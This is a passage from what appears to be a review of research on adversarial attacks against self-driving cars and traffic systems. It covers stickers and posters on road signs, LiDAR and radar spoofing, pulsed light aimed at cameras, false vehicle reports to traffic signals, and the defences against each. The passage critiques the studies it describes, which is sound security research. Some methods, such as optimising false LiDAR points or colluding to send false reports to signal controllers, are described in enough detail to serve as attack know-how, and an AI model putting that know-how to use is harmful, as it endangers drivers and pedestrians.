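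Treating the frames as independent is a simplification. Neighbouring frames have nearly the same light, angle and distance, so failures tend to come in runs. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the chances would go back to 95% and 10%. The chances in a real approach to a sign lie somewhere between those figures and the ones for independent frames.

A car may also need more than one frame to store a sign. Wang and colleagues found that one second was long enough but did not establish the minimum. Their formula therefore divides the approach into m segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign. If an attack succeeds at rate f in every segment, then

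chance of hiding a sign throughout = fᵐ

chance of registering a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

When f varies with distance, the formula multiplies the separate rates instead. An attack that always works on the far half of the approach and never on the near half has an average rate of 50%, but against a system with memory it never hides a sign and always plants a false one.

The team applied the formula to the three hiding attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second. The white-box columns show results for the detector each attack was designed against, and the transfer columns show the average over six other detectors.

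| Hiding attack | Frames, white-box | Whole approach, white-box | Frames, transfer | Whole approach, transfer | Successes on production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

SIB also has a version that creates false stop signs. It looked weaker than the hiding version when measured frame by frame, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6% in the white-box case and 64.2% with transfer.

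Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason why so few attacks worked on the production cars. Their own results make this doubtful for stop signs, because the one car without sign memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car on which two of them worked had it. Memory may still explain the failed attacks on speed-limit signs, since all three cars that read those signs had it.

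The team also drove at only 5 mph, the limit in the car park, which gave each car far longer to detect the sign than it would have on a road. By their formula, an attack with a 50% chance of hiding a sign from a car at 30 mph would have less than a 2% chance at 5 mph. The production-car results may therefore understate what these attacks could do in traffic.

Neither formula covers attacks like the original stickers, which turn one sign into another, and Wang and colleagues leave these for a separate study. What a car displays would depend on the most distant frames if it keeps its first reading, but on the nearest frames, at least for speed limits, if a later reading replaces the first. The graffiti words that failed only at close range would work well under the first rule and badly under the second.

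### Would the car drive through?

The production-car tests measured what the car recognised or displayed, but whether a self-driving car would cross the stop line also depends on when it has to brake. Ningfei Wang's team had already simulated this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then made a simulated car with a complete driving system miss the sign at the same rates.

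When the car stopped reliably for a clean sign at speeds from 25 to 35 mph, none of the five pairings of attack and detector made it cross the line. The attacks failed at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign in order to stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. SIB hid the sign from one detector in 53% of frames overall, but the detector still found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker was following the sign well before the car had to brake.

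The averages also overstated the attack's effect. RP2 had an average success rate of 71% against an older detector, YOLO v2, but five of the nine distance bands in that average were beyond 20 m, where the detector never found even the clean sign. Over the four nearer bands, the detector missed the altered sign about 35% of the time and the clean one about 24%.

The team then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter to the car, from where a detector first finds the sign to where the car must brake. They also gave more weight to the sizes at which the sign appears for longest. The rate of stop-line violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly targeted, which a better-informed attacker could correct.

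The older attacks sometimes worked. With other tracking and braking settings at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with about 98% for the redesigned version. The original caused none when the car could brake hard. A car that brakes more gently has to react from further away, where this attack works better. An older T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from the detector led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The finding that published attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies only to stop signs under one set of conditions.

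The simulation also treated frames as independent. If misses cluster on a real road, the tracker is more likely to drop the sign, so the simulation may somewhat underestimate the attacks' effect.

### False signs on production cars

If memory makes it easier to fake a sign than to hide one, fake signs should work better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fake signs on two production cars from leading brands. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector mistakes for a road sign. The search favors images that the detector reads as the chosen sign and that match a text description without the sign's obvious features, such as the word "STOP".

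The team drove each car past a poster ten times with the poster in front of the car and ten times with it off to the side, while a passenger watched the display. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. One car showed a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other showed a false "children crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%.

This fits the prediction from spatial memorisation, but it isn't a direct comparison. The attack is newer than the three hiding attacks, the signs differ, and some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The cars only displayed the false signs. Ma and colleagues report unnecessary stops in all ten runs with a false stop sign, but only in simulation. Three older posters caused no unnecessary stops, mainly because the detector recognised them too late to affect the car's decision.

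The DiffSign posters were not always discreet. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the images for real signs, and only 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the false speed limit worked in over 96% of frames in all conditions.

Other recent experiments have used research models, some in conditions very different from those on a road. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patches around the edges of signs but printed them on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a rotating infrared display in front of real stop and 30 km/h signs and photographed them from 5 to 20 m. The classifiers often misread the speed limit when the display's lights were on but always read it correctly when they were off, so the light caused the errors rather than the display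 blocking the sign. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches that a model read as stop signs. Several patches fooled the model at high rates but did not make the vehicle stop.

### Defences for signs

Because the car remembers signs, a defence against a hiding attack also has to restore detection of the sign only once before the car passes it, whereas a defence against a false sign has to work every time the car might store one. Wang and colleagues pointed this out but did not test any defences.

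Ma and colleagues tested several against their false signs, with poor results. Compressing, blurring or adding noise to the image blocked some of the posters at high strength, but others still got through. Three other defences look for suspicious patches and remove them:

| Defence | False signs still detected | Effect on real signs |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | Detector still found 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
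| NutNet | 44% | Detector found only 4% |

NutNet is unusable on roads because it also removes nearly all the real signs. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's content matches the label the model gives it, caught the posters without text but missed those with text. Ma and colleagues do not report optimising posters against any of these defences, so their attack was not fully adaptive. Even so, trying different descriptions in the image generator was enough to get past ContraNet.

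The study proposes making detectors rely more on the words and numbers on a sign. When researchers removed the text from generated stop signs, only 19% of the images still looked like stop signs to people, but the detector accepted 82%. A detector that required the text would force an attacker to include it, and people would then be more likely to notice the false sign. The idea is sensible, but the study did not test it, and a car that passed the text to a language model could become vulnerable to signs with written commands.

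*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains sign classifiers with help from a model that relates images to language. In its physical test, four classifiers each read photographs of a real 35 mph sign with RP2 patches on it, taken at four distances. The defence, LAMDA, raised correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. All the photographs were taken from less than 5 m away, much closer than a car would normally be when it first reads a sign. The patches were also designed against fixed models, not the defended ones, and the paper leaves an adaptive attack to future work.

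## False readings from LiDAR, radar and depth cameras

False distance readings can make a car misjudge where an object is, miss it, or detect an obstacle on an empty road, whereas altered signs make the car misidentify an object.

### How the sensors measure distance

LiDAR fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. The distance to whatever reflected a pulse is

distance = c × t / 2

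where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An echo from 20 m away takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and every extra 10 nanoseconds adds 1.5 m. Each echo becomes a point in a three-dimensional point cloud, and a neural network searches the cloud for cars and people.

An attacker who detects the LiDAR's pulses can fire a laser back after a chosen delay, which adds a false point at a chosen distance. If the LiDAR fires in a predictable sequence, the attacker can time the false echo to follow the next pulse, so the point can appear closer to the car than the attacker is.

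*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors, which need no electronics, to create false LiDAR readings. A mirror can deflect a pulse onto another object and back, so the LiDAR places that object behind the mirror, along the pulse's original direction. If the deflected pulse never returns, the LiDAR detects nothing in that direction.

Automotive radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies is proportional to the object's distance. If the frequency rises by 10 MHz per microsecond, an object 30 m away produces a gap of 2 MHz. A false signal that produces a 1 MHz gap would appear as an object 15 m away. Radar also measures speed, so a convincing false object has to move plausibly. The 2026 *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan cites attacks that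 manipulated these signals to create false obstacles, and others that used radio interference to hide real ones.

Stereo cameras photograph the same scene from two positions a known distance apart. Software finds the same detail in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways:

distance = focal length × camera separation / shift

When two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 12 cm apart, the rear of a car 12 m ahead shifts by 10 pixels between their images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, each stripe looks like its neighbours. Software that matches a stripe to one of its neighbours in the other image measures a shift of 15 or 5 pixels, and puts the car at 8 m or 24 m.

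### Sixty false points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, detect a nonexistent obstacle a few metres ahead. Their laser could reliably add about 60 points to the output of a real LiDAR unit, all within a narrow angle. A real car that close returns about 2,000 points. They added the false points to recorded road scenes, trying 100 directions and 100 random shapes, but Apollo never detected the false obstacle.

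They then used their full access to the model to search for an arrangement of points that it would accept. The search could rotate the group of points, move it nearer or farther and stretch its height, all of which the laser could reproduce. Following the gradient from one starting position often got stuck, so they started from many. With 60 points, the attack succeeded in about 75% of the scenes. An arrangement designed for one moment still worked more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next second and a half, so the attack did not need perfect timing.

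The attack worked partly because Apollo, when preparing the data, flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above, which discarded much of the height information. Ordinary echoes from the road surface could then merge with the false points. In one case, 20 false points became an obstacle of 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a moving car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and another kept a car waiting after the light turned green. The simulator has no physics engine, so the car moves exactly as the software plans. Stopping that fast requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, more than most road cars can manage, so the result shows that the software decided to brake but is little evidence of how a real car would move.

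Cao and colleagues ran their laser experiments indoors and did not test a whole vehicle. They acknowledged that keeping a laser aimed at the LiDAR on a moving car might be difficult. Their attack also relied on the LiDAR's regular firing sequence, and one defence they proposed was to make that sequence unpredictable. In work presented in 2024 and 2025, Sato and colleagues tested newer LiDAR units and moving vehicles, so the 2019 experiment is a poor guide to what lasers can do to current cars.

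### Checking for empty space

A detector may accept 60 points as a car, even though a real car returns 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to occlusion, the blocking of one object by another. A car mostly hidden behind a truck returns only a few points, and a good detector must still recognise it. The three types of detector they studied had learned to accept cars with few points regardless of whether anything was in the way, so they also accepted a similarly sparse set of points directly ahead, where nothing blocked the view.

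The earlier attack needed the model's parameters, and none of 20 arrangements of points optimised for a newer version of Apollo fooled the other two detectors. Sun and colleagues developed a much easier attack that needed no access to the models. They generated the points that a partly hidden car would return and placed them close in front of the victim vehicle. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time. The tests used around 15,000 recorded point clouds from KITTI, a German driving dataset, so the 80% figure is for the detectors alone, rather than a complete driving system.

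The same physics offers a defence. A laser pulse that returns from a wall 30 m away must have passed through empty space on the way. If a detector reports a car 6 m ahead but most of the pulses aimed at it came back from farther off, the supposed car is mostly empty space. Sun and colleagues' defence, CARLO, makes two checks of this kind:

1. It measures how much of the space inside the detected box is free.
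2. It looks at where the points lie within the wedge of space that spreads out from the sensor through the box. A solid car should block the view, so there should be few points behind it.

CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5% and needs no change to the detector. SVF, a redesigned detector that also uses the view from the LiDAR's own position, reduced the rate to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues judged that attackers would find CARLO's physical rules very hard or impossible to break.

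Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* later reported that its frustum attack got past CARLO, SVF and a third defence, ShadowCatcher. The checks still make sense for rejecting crude phantoms, but the 5.5% and 2.3% figures come from the attacks that Sun and colleagues tested and may not hold for others.

### Does sensor fusion protect a car?

The usual defense against all these attacks is to combine sensors. A laser that creates false LiDAR readings does not affect the camera or radar, so the car can compare readings from all three and reject an object that only one has detected. Cao and colleagues recommended sensor fusion but warned that most of the sensors must be working correctly.

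Fusion seems to help against some attacks. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several sensors. It also identified LiDAR as the critical sensor, which suggests that fusion protects less well against attacks on LiDAR, because a system that relies mainly on LiDAR for position can correct the camera's mistakes more easily than the LiDAR's. The paper proposes a monitor that checks for disagreement between sensors, and a design that tracks objects separately and combines them later.

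The argument for fusion depends on three conditions, and attacks exist against each of them.

Combining sensors helps detect false readings only if their measurements can conflict. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The frustum attack exploits this by adding false LiDAR points along the line of sight to a real car. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors agree on direction, but the LiDAR data places the car at the wrong distance. Researchers at Duke used this attack to deceive six perception designs, some using LiDAR alone and others combining it with a camera.

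Cross-checking sensors is a reliable defence only if the attacker cannot deceive several of them at once. In 2021 a team led by Yulong Cao designed a 3D-printed object to deceive camera and LiDAR together. A single object can do this because its shape affects both the laser echoes and the camera image. The attacker does not need to aim lasers or synchronise signals, and the sensors agree because both are detecting a real object.

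Finally, the system has to compare the sensors' evidence in a way that exposes a conflict. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately and the car compares the results. In early fusion, the system attaches information from the camera image to each LiDAR point and a single network makes the decision. There are no separate detections to compare, so any check for disagreement has to be learned or added. Even with late fusion, a conflict between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. If only the LiDAR reports an obstacle, the car must risk either braking unnecessarily or hitting something the camera missed.

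Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who projects an infrared image for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR. They pasted pictures of real cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, along with LiDAR points for the same objects. The detector accepted 342 of the phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

These numbers are weaker evidence against fusion than they look. The phantoms were copies of real objects with realistic points, which a good detector is supposed to find. The study also did not test the false LiDAR points without the pictures, so nobody can tell whether the pictures made any difference. The points alone may have been enough, because the detector was built around PointPillars, one of the three LiDAR models that Sun and colleagues had already fooled about 80% of the time with only LiDAR points,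 though at different distances and with different phantoms. Khan and Hasan describe the detector's confidence as alarmingly high, but accepted pedestrians averaged only 0.56 when the threshold for success was 0.5.

The simulation used no projector, LiDAR spoofer or vehicle. Filters in car cameras block most infrared light, sunlight weakens the projected image, and too much laser power can overwhelm the camera so that no pedestrian appears. The false image and false LiDAR points also have to be synchronized. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm in 50 milliseconds, so a delay that short is enough to separate a phantom pedestrian's image from its LiDAR points. The simulation therefore shows how a detector responds if an attack overcomes all these problems, without establishing that an attacker can overcome them.

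Sensor fusion generally makes a system harder to attack, especially through the camera alone. But it doesn't count as a defence against a particular attack until someone has tested that attack on the specific fusion system.

### Stereo cameras and shared perception

Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggested countering the frustum attack by giving cars optical depth measurement or letting them share data with nearby cars. Either would provide a second estimate of distance, but researchers have since attacked both methods.

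Stereo cameras can measure depth, but repeated patterns cause errors. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system measured part of the vehicle ahead as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The error occurred with both conventional matching software and neural networks, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough to cause it.

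The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test facility, which makes this one of the more realistic experiments on distance sensors. But the announcement gives no success rates and does not make clear whether the test car braked. The full study is due at a security conference in November 2026.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the same error can happen without an attacker, for example when a car approaches a striped fence. That gives manufacturers a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely. For conventional software, the team's fix detects a repeated pattern and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models instead of just training them on more striped pictures.

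Shared perception, also called cooperative perception, lets a car use what other vehicles have detected, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. It also lets an attacker send false data over the network without aiming a laser or printing an object. Zhang and colleagues studied this attack and a countermeasure in 2024.

*From Threat to Trust* (2025) presents SOMBRA, an attack on systems that use an attention mechanism to decide how much weight each vehicle's contribution gets. SOMBRA makes small changes to the shared data that lead the victim's model to miss real objects. It succeeded 99% of the time, whether the target was one object or many, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the other honest vehicles. The paper's proposed defence, LUCIA, adjusts the weights according to how trustworthy each contribution appears. It worked against about 95% of the attacks on single objects and cut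 the removal of many objects at once by more than 90%. These rates measure only what the model detected and don't show how a vehicle would drive.

Any defence that compares vehicles' reports is limited because honest cars can't directly contradict a false report about places outside their own view, where shared perception is most useful.

### Pulsed light

Fusion also depends on the camera, because LiDAR and radar are poor at reading signs, lane markings and traffic lights. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues found a way to disrupt the camera image before any neural network receives it (*Lights, Camera, Attack*, 2026).

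Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) processing for scenes with both bright and dark areas. They take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark, and merge them into one picture. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. A pulsing light can add a lot of light to one exposure and little to the next, so the merged picture may be too bright, too dark or low in contrast.

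In a dim room, the picture from a Wyze home security camera had a median brightness of 11.2. A steady light raised it to 68.2 and random flashing raised it to 81.5, but the attack, which also shone a light at the camera, lowered it to 9.0. The camera switched on its own night lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the trials with steady light or random flashing.

The team tested seven cameras this way and compared the attack with both kinds of ordinary light. The table gives the share of frames that lost at least 80% of their brightness.

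| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (HDR not in use) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

The camera that was not using HDR, which serves as a control, rarely lost 80% of its brightness, but it lost at least half in 27% to 30% of frames. Other parts of the camera's processing must therefore cause some of the disruption, although the most extreme darkening seems to be linked to HDR.

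The driving test used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot software, in a parked car with the light 3 m directly in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under the attack, it displayed neither. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and had glare around them. Domeke and colleagues had no access to OpenPilot's internal calculations and do not claim that it failed to detect anything or would have driven badly.

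The attack is also mainly a problem at night. In simulation, it changed the daytime picture by less than about 8% even at close range, and its effect fell sharply beyond about 10 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in less than a second, so a roadside attacker would have very little time. A light on a vehicle just ahead could stay in range longer, but the study did not test this.

Flashing lights can also disrupt detection without an attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that emergency vehicle lights made detectors' confidence rise and fall, including in commercial driver-assistance systems, and that the effect was stronger in the dark.

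As a defence, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure whose brightness doesn't fit before merging the rest. In simulated night scenes, this caught all 756 corrupted exposures without rejecting a clean one, and cut the median brightness error from about 60% to 13%. However, the simulations corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and a real light could affect more than one. The prototype would also have to be much faster to work in a car, because it took 109 milliseconds per picture and a camera running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.

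### Tape on the sensor

Researchers from Munich presented the perspective-shift attack at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker sticks a special tape over the car's LiDAR or camera, and so does not have to aim at a moving car. This requires physical contact with the car, but the sensors are on the outside and few owners check them for tape. The tape could affect every journey until someone removes it. Laskov mentions no success rates and no test on a whole vehicle in this short account.

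## Traffic signals and traffic forecasts

A traffic signal controls all the traffic at a junction, so an attacker who sends it false data can delay hundreds of drivers. All the attacks described here took place in simulation.

### How a trained controller chooses a green light

A fixed-time signal repeats the same timetable whatever the traffic. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can produce a controller that responds to the queues instead. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, use a typical design for a junction with four approaches, the roads that lead into it:

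1. Every 10 seconds, the controller receives two numbers for each of eight incoming lanes, the length of the queue and the time its first vehicle has waited.
2. A neural network turns these 16 numbers into a score for each of eight phases. A phase is a set of movements that can have a green light together without conflict.
3. The signal shows the phase with the highest score for the next 10 seconds. If the phase changes, the first 3 seconds are yellow.

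The controller learns in simulated traffic, where it gets a reward after each interval:

reward = (fall in waiting time) / 200 + (fall in queue length) / 40

Waiting time here is the sum, in seconds, of the waits of the first vehicle in each lane, and queue length is the total number of queuing vehicles. If the waiting time falls from 150 to 90 seconds and the queues shrink from 24 vehicles to 16, the reward is 60/200 + 8/40 = 0.5. Training makes the controller more likely to make choices that lead to high rewards, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. The Cologne controller made 100,000 decisions in training, over about 12 days of simulated traffic. Its junction was a simulated copy of a real one, and vehicles there then waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 under a fixed timetable.

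The network cannot check whether the 16 numbers are accurate. If they come from sensors in the road, an attacker has to tamper with the sensors or their wiring. But a city can also collect them by radio from vehicles, in which case anyone who controls a vehicle's transmitter can send a false report. Since the controller has learned to give green time to long queues, it also gives green time to falsely reported ones.

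### One late car

The problem predates learned controllers. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that had already run at real junctions in Arizona and California, where it reduced total delay by 26.6%. I-SIG uses a planning algorithm and no neural network. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and the algorithm calculates the sequence of green lights with the lowest total delay.

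The attacker in this study controls one car, which gives its true identity but reports a false position and speed. Although there were around 100 vehicles at the junction, the most harmful false report raised total delay by an average of 68.1% across 873 simulated traffic situations.

The cause was that the developers had limited the software to planning two stages ahead, since the roadside computer had only a few seconds to calculate each plan. Each phase then appeared only once in a plan, and the algorithm had to fit every approaching vehicle into that one green period. A false car due to arrive very late therefore kept its light green while real cars waited on the other roads. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

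They conclude that the attack leaves traffic 23.4% worse off than without I-SIG, since 0.734 × 1.681 is about 1.234. This is only a rough estimate, because it multiplies a benefit measured in one setting by a harm simulated in another.

When the algorithm planned five stages ahead, it could postpone the late car to a second green period, and the increase in delay fell to 11.5%. A faster roadside computer would therefore seem to solve most of the problem, but only if nearly every vehicle has a transmitter. When fewer than 95% have one, I-SIG estimates where the other vehicles are. A single car that falsely reports having stopped far back in a lane then causes I-SIG to add a whole queue ahead of that car to its estimate.

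Chen and colleagues tested this second lie in a one-hour traffic simulation, using a map of a real junction and vehicle counts from their own video of it. With five-stage planning, the lie raised total delay by 133% to 193%, depending on how many vehicles had transmitters. Under the same conditions, the late-car lie raised total delay by 46% to 64% with two-stage planning. Longer planning did more harm here because the algorithm could postpone the same real cars repeatedly. Queues for left turns eventually spilled into the other lanes and blocked whole approaches. In one run, 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took over seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

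These attackers could run I-SIG's algorithm themselves to find the most effective false data to send. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who could not, and who first had to train a substitute model of the control logic. They report that the attack still increased delay at the junction significantly.

### Thirty colluding cars

Drivers might also lie to get through the lights faster. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, where controllers trained by reinforcement learning ran 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could claim to be as many as ten vehicles. The attack did not require knowledge of how the controllers worked. The colluding vehicles also used reinforcement learning, to decide how many vehicles to claim at each junction.

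| Behaviour of the 30 vehicles | Their average wait | Average wait of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always claim ten vehicles | 1.95 s | 37.6 s |
| Learned strategy | 1.15 s | 40.9 s |

The learned strategy saved the colluders about 14 seconds each, or 425 seconds in total. The other 463 vehicles waited almost 16 seconds longer each, or about 7,200 seconds in total, which is about 17 times what the colluders saved. The exact ratio is uncertain because the other vehicles' waits varied a lot across the five runs.

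Most of the benefit came from claiming ten vehicles every time, and learning when to claim fewer saved less than another second. This weakens one defence that Qu and colleagues suggest, updating the controllers often so that colluders have to relearn their strategy. They estimate that this learning might take a year or more on real roads, but drivers who always claim the maximum don't need to learn when to claim fewer.

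### What an attacker needs to know

Saleh and colleagues tested this on their Cologne controller, in a paper submitted for publication in 2026. Their attacker sees the signal's phases and the queues on one approach, and can only add false vehicles to those queues. The attacker can't hide real vehicles or change the reports from the other three approaches.

In the most elaborate version of the attack, the attacker records which phase follows which queues, trains a neural network to predict the controller's next phase, and uses PGD on this network to choose the false queue lengths. The network predicted the right phase 79% of the time, and 99% with reports from all four approaches, but the attack worked about equally well in both cases.

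| Attack | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Learned copy, one approach visible | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Learned copy, all approaches visible | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Full access to the controller, same limits | 17.0 s | Not reported |
| Full access, limits dropped | 56.4 s | Not reported |

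The two full-access results come from a separate set of runs, in which the learned copy's result was 16.4 seconds. Differences of about a second between the middle rows therefore mean little.

Knowing the model gave the attacker almost no advantage because there was so little to decide. In an image attack, the gradient shows which way to change each of thousands of pixels. In this attack, the attacker controls only the queue lengths in two lanes and can only increase them. Longer queues attract more green time, so the best attack is nearly always to increase both as far as possible, and PGD produced the same attack.

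Random inflation probably did less harm because it added fewer false vehicles. With a limit of 20 vehicles per lane, it caused about as much delay as the learned copy did with a limit of 10, as expected if the random numbers averaged about half the maximum.

The 56-second result is for an attacker who can raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, for example to hide a real queue on another road. A roadside attacker on one approach could not do this, but someone who had broken into the controller's data link could. The comparison does not include an attacker who has this control but lacks access to the model, so it does not show how much of the extra damage depends on knowing the model. That knowledge may matter much more when the attacker can alter 16 numbers in either direction.

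The learned copy still lets the attacker choose between causing delay in general and getting green lights for their own road. This choice has limited value because even the simple rule put nearly all the delay on the other roads, where vehicles waited 18.3 seconds compared with 2.1 on the attacker's. The learned copy also sent false data at only 77% of decisions, whereas the simple rule did so every time. Sending false data less often might make the attack harder to detect, but Saleh and colleagues did not test this.

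The attacker gained little. With the learned copy and up to 10 false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average on the other roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attacker's road had a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. At a junction that already works this well, the attack makes more sense as sabotage than as a way to save time.

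The controller in the table was also unusually vulnerable. Five others, trained the same way from different random starting points, had an average wait of 11.9 seconds under the learned-copy attack with the 10-vehicle limit. Every attack within the limits left the average wait below the fixed timetable's 38.9 seconds. A better timetable might narrow that gap, but the result is a reason to try protecting the data before giving up on adaptive signals.

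### Attacks on traffic forecasts

Cities and navigation services also use machine learning to predict traffic. A typical forecasting model takes recent speeds from hundreds of road sensors and predicts the speed at each one over the next hour. Congestion spreads along roads, so the model combines readings from sensors on connected roads. A false reading at one place can therefore alter the forecast at another.

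Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked several models of this kind. In their main test, which used recorded speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the attacker could alter 10% of the sensors. An attacker who wants to make a forecast worse would ideally know the true future speeds, but nobody does yet. Liu and colleagues therefore used the model's own forecast, with a little random noise, as a stand-in. The attack has three steps:

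1. Calculate how strongly each sensor's readings affect the error relative to the stand-in.
2. Choose the most influential 10% of sensors, which can change as traffic changes.
3. Use PGD to alter the readings of those sensors only.

Liu and colleagues measured the result mainly by mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual speeds. If the actual speed is 58, an unattacked forecast of 60 has an error of 2 and an attacked forecast of 50 has an error of 8. A second measure is the gap between the attacked and unattacked forecasts, which is 10 here. They call the first measure "global" and the second "local", although both cover all the sensors.

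In the Bay Area test, the attack raised the global error from 1.98 to 6.13. The paper describes this as a 67.8% degradation because it divides the increase by the error under attack. Dividing by the original error, as is usual, gives an increase of about 210%. The effect was much smaller on data from Los Angeles, where the error rose from 6.35 to at most 7.94.

Selecting sensors carefully helped only sometimes. On the main Bay Area model, an attacker who picked sensors at random but still optimised the false readings raised the error to 5.90, compared with 6.13 when the sensors were carefully selected. On another model, the full method raised the error to about 15, compared with 5.5 for ordinary PGD on random sensors, but these two attacks also calculated their false readings differently. An attacker without access to the main model could still raise its error to 4.56 by using a substitute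 model.

The attacks could change a sensor's reading by up to half of the full speed range. Liu and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible to people, but an operator might well notice about 30 sensors reporting speeds so different from those at nearby sensors.

In the team's tests, adversarial training reduced the error under attacks on randomly chosen sensors from 6.15 to 2.47. It raised the error on unaltered data only slightly, from 2.03 to 2.09. But the comparison omits the team's strongest attack, which had raised the undefended model's error to 6.47, so the defence's performance against that attack is unknown.

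Liu and colleagues did not measure how the bad forecasts would affect routes or signals. The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Traffic Simulation and Cybersecurity Strategies Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write a traffic simulation, an attack and a defence. Vehicles in a simulated road network chose their routes from travel times that other vehicles broadcast, and false times sent them onto congested roads. A filter that rejected times far from the majority reduced the delay, but the paper gives no figures for the effect of the attack or the filter. The vehicles also used the reported times directly, without a learned forecast. It is therefore unclear how much a given forecast error slows real traffic, especially as a navigation service can correct its forecast once cars start to slow down.

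### Defences

A digital signature proves which device sent a message but does not verify the message's contents. Chen and colleagues assumed that every message to I-SIG carried a valid signature, and their attack still worked because the attacker's car signed its own false reports. An attacker with stolen credentials can also send false messages with valid signatures.

Signatures can, however, limit how many vehicles one attacker imitates. In Monaco, a colluder that claimed to be ten vehicles would have needed several certificates. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend stricter control of certificates, although they warn that privacy concerns make this difficult. Stricter control would also restrict the Cologne attack. Saleh and colleagues write that a single compromised vehicle is enough, but state that they do not claim one authenticated vehicle can appear as many. Their attacker needs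 either several false identities or control of a device that reports the queue for the whole approach.

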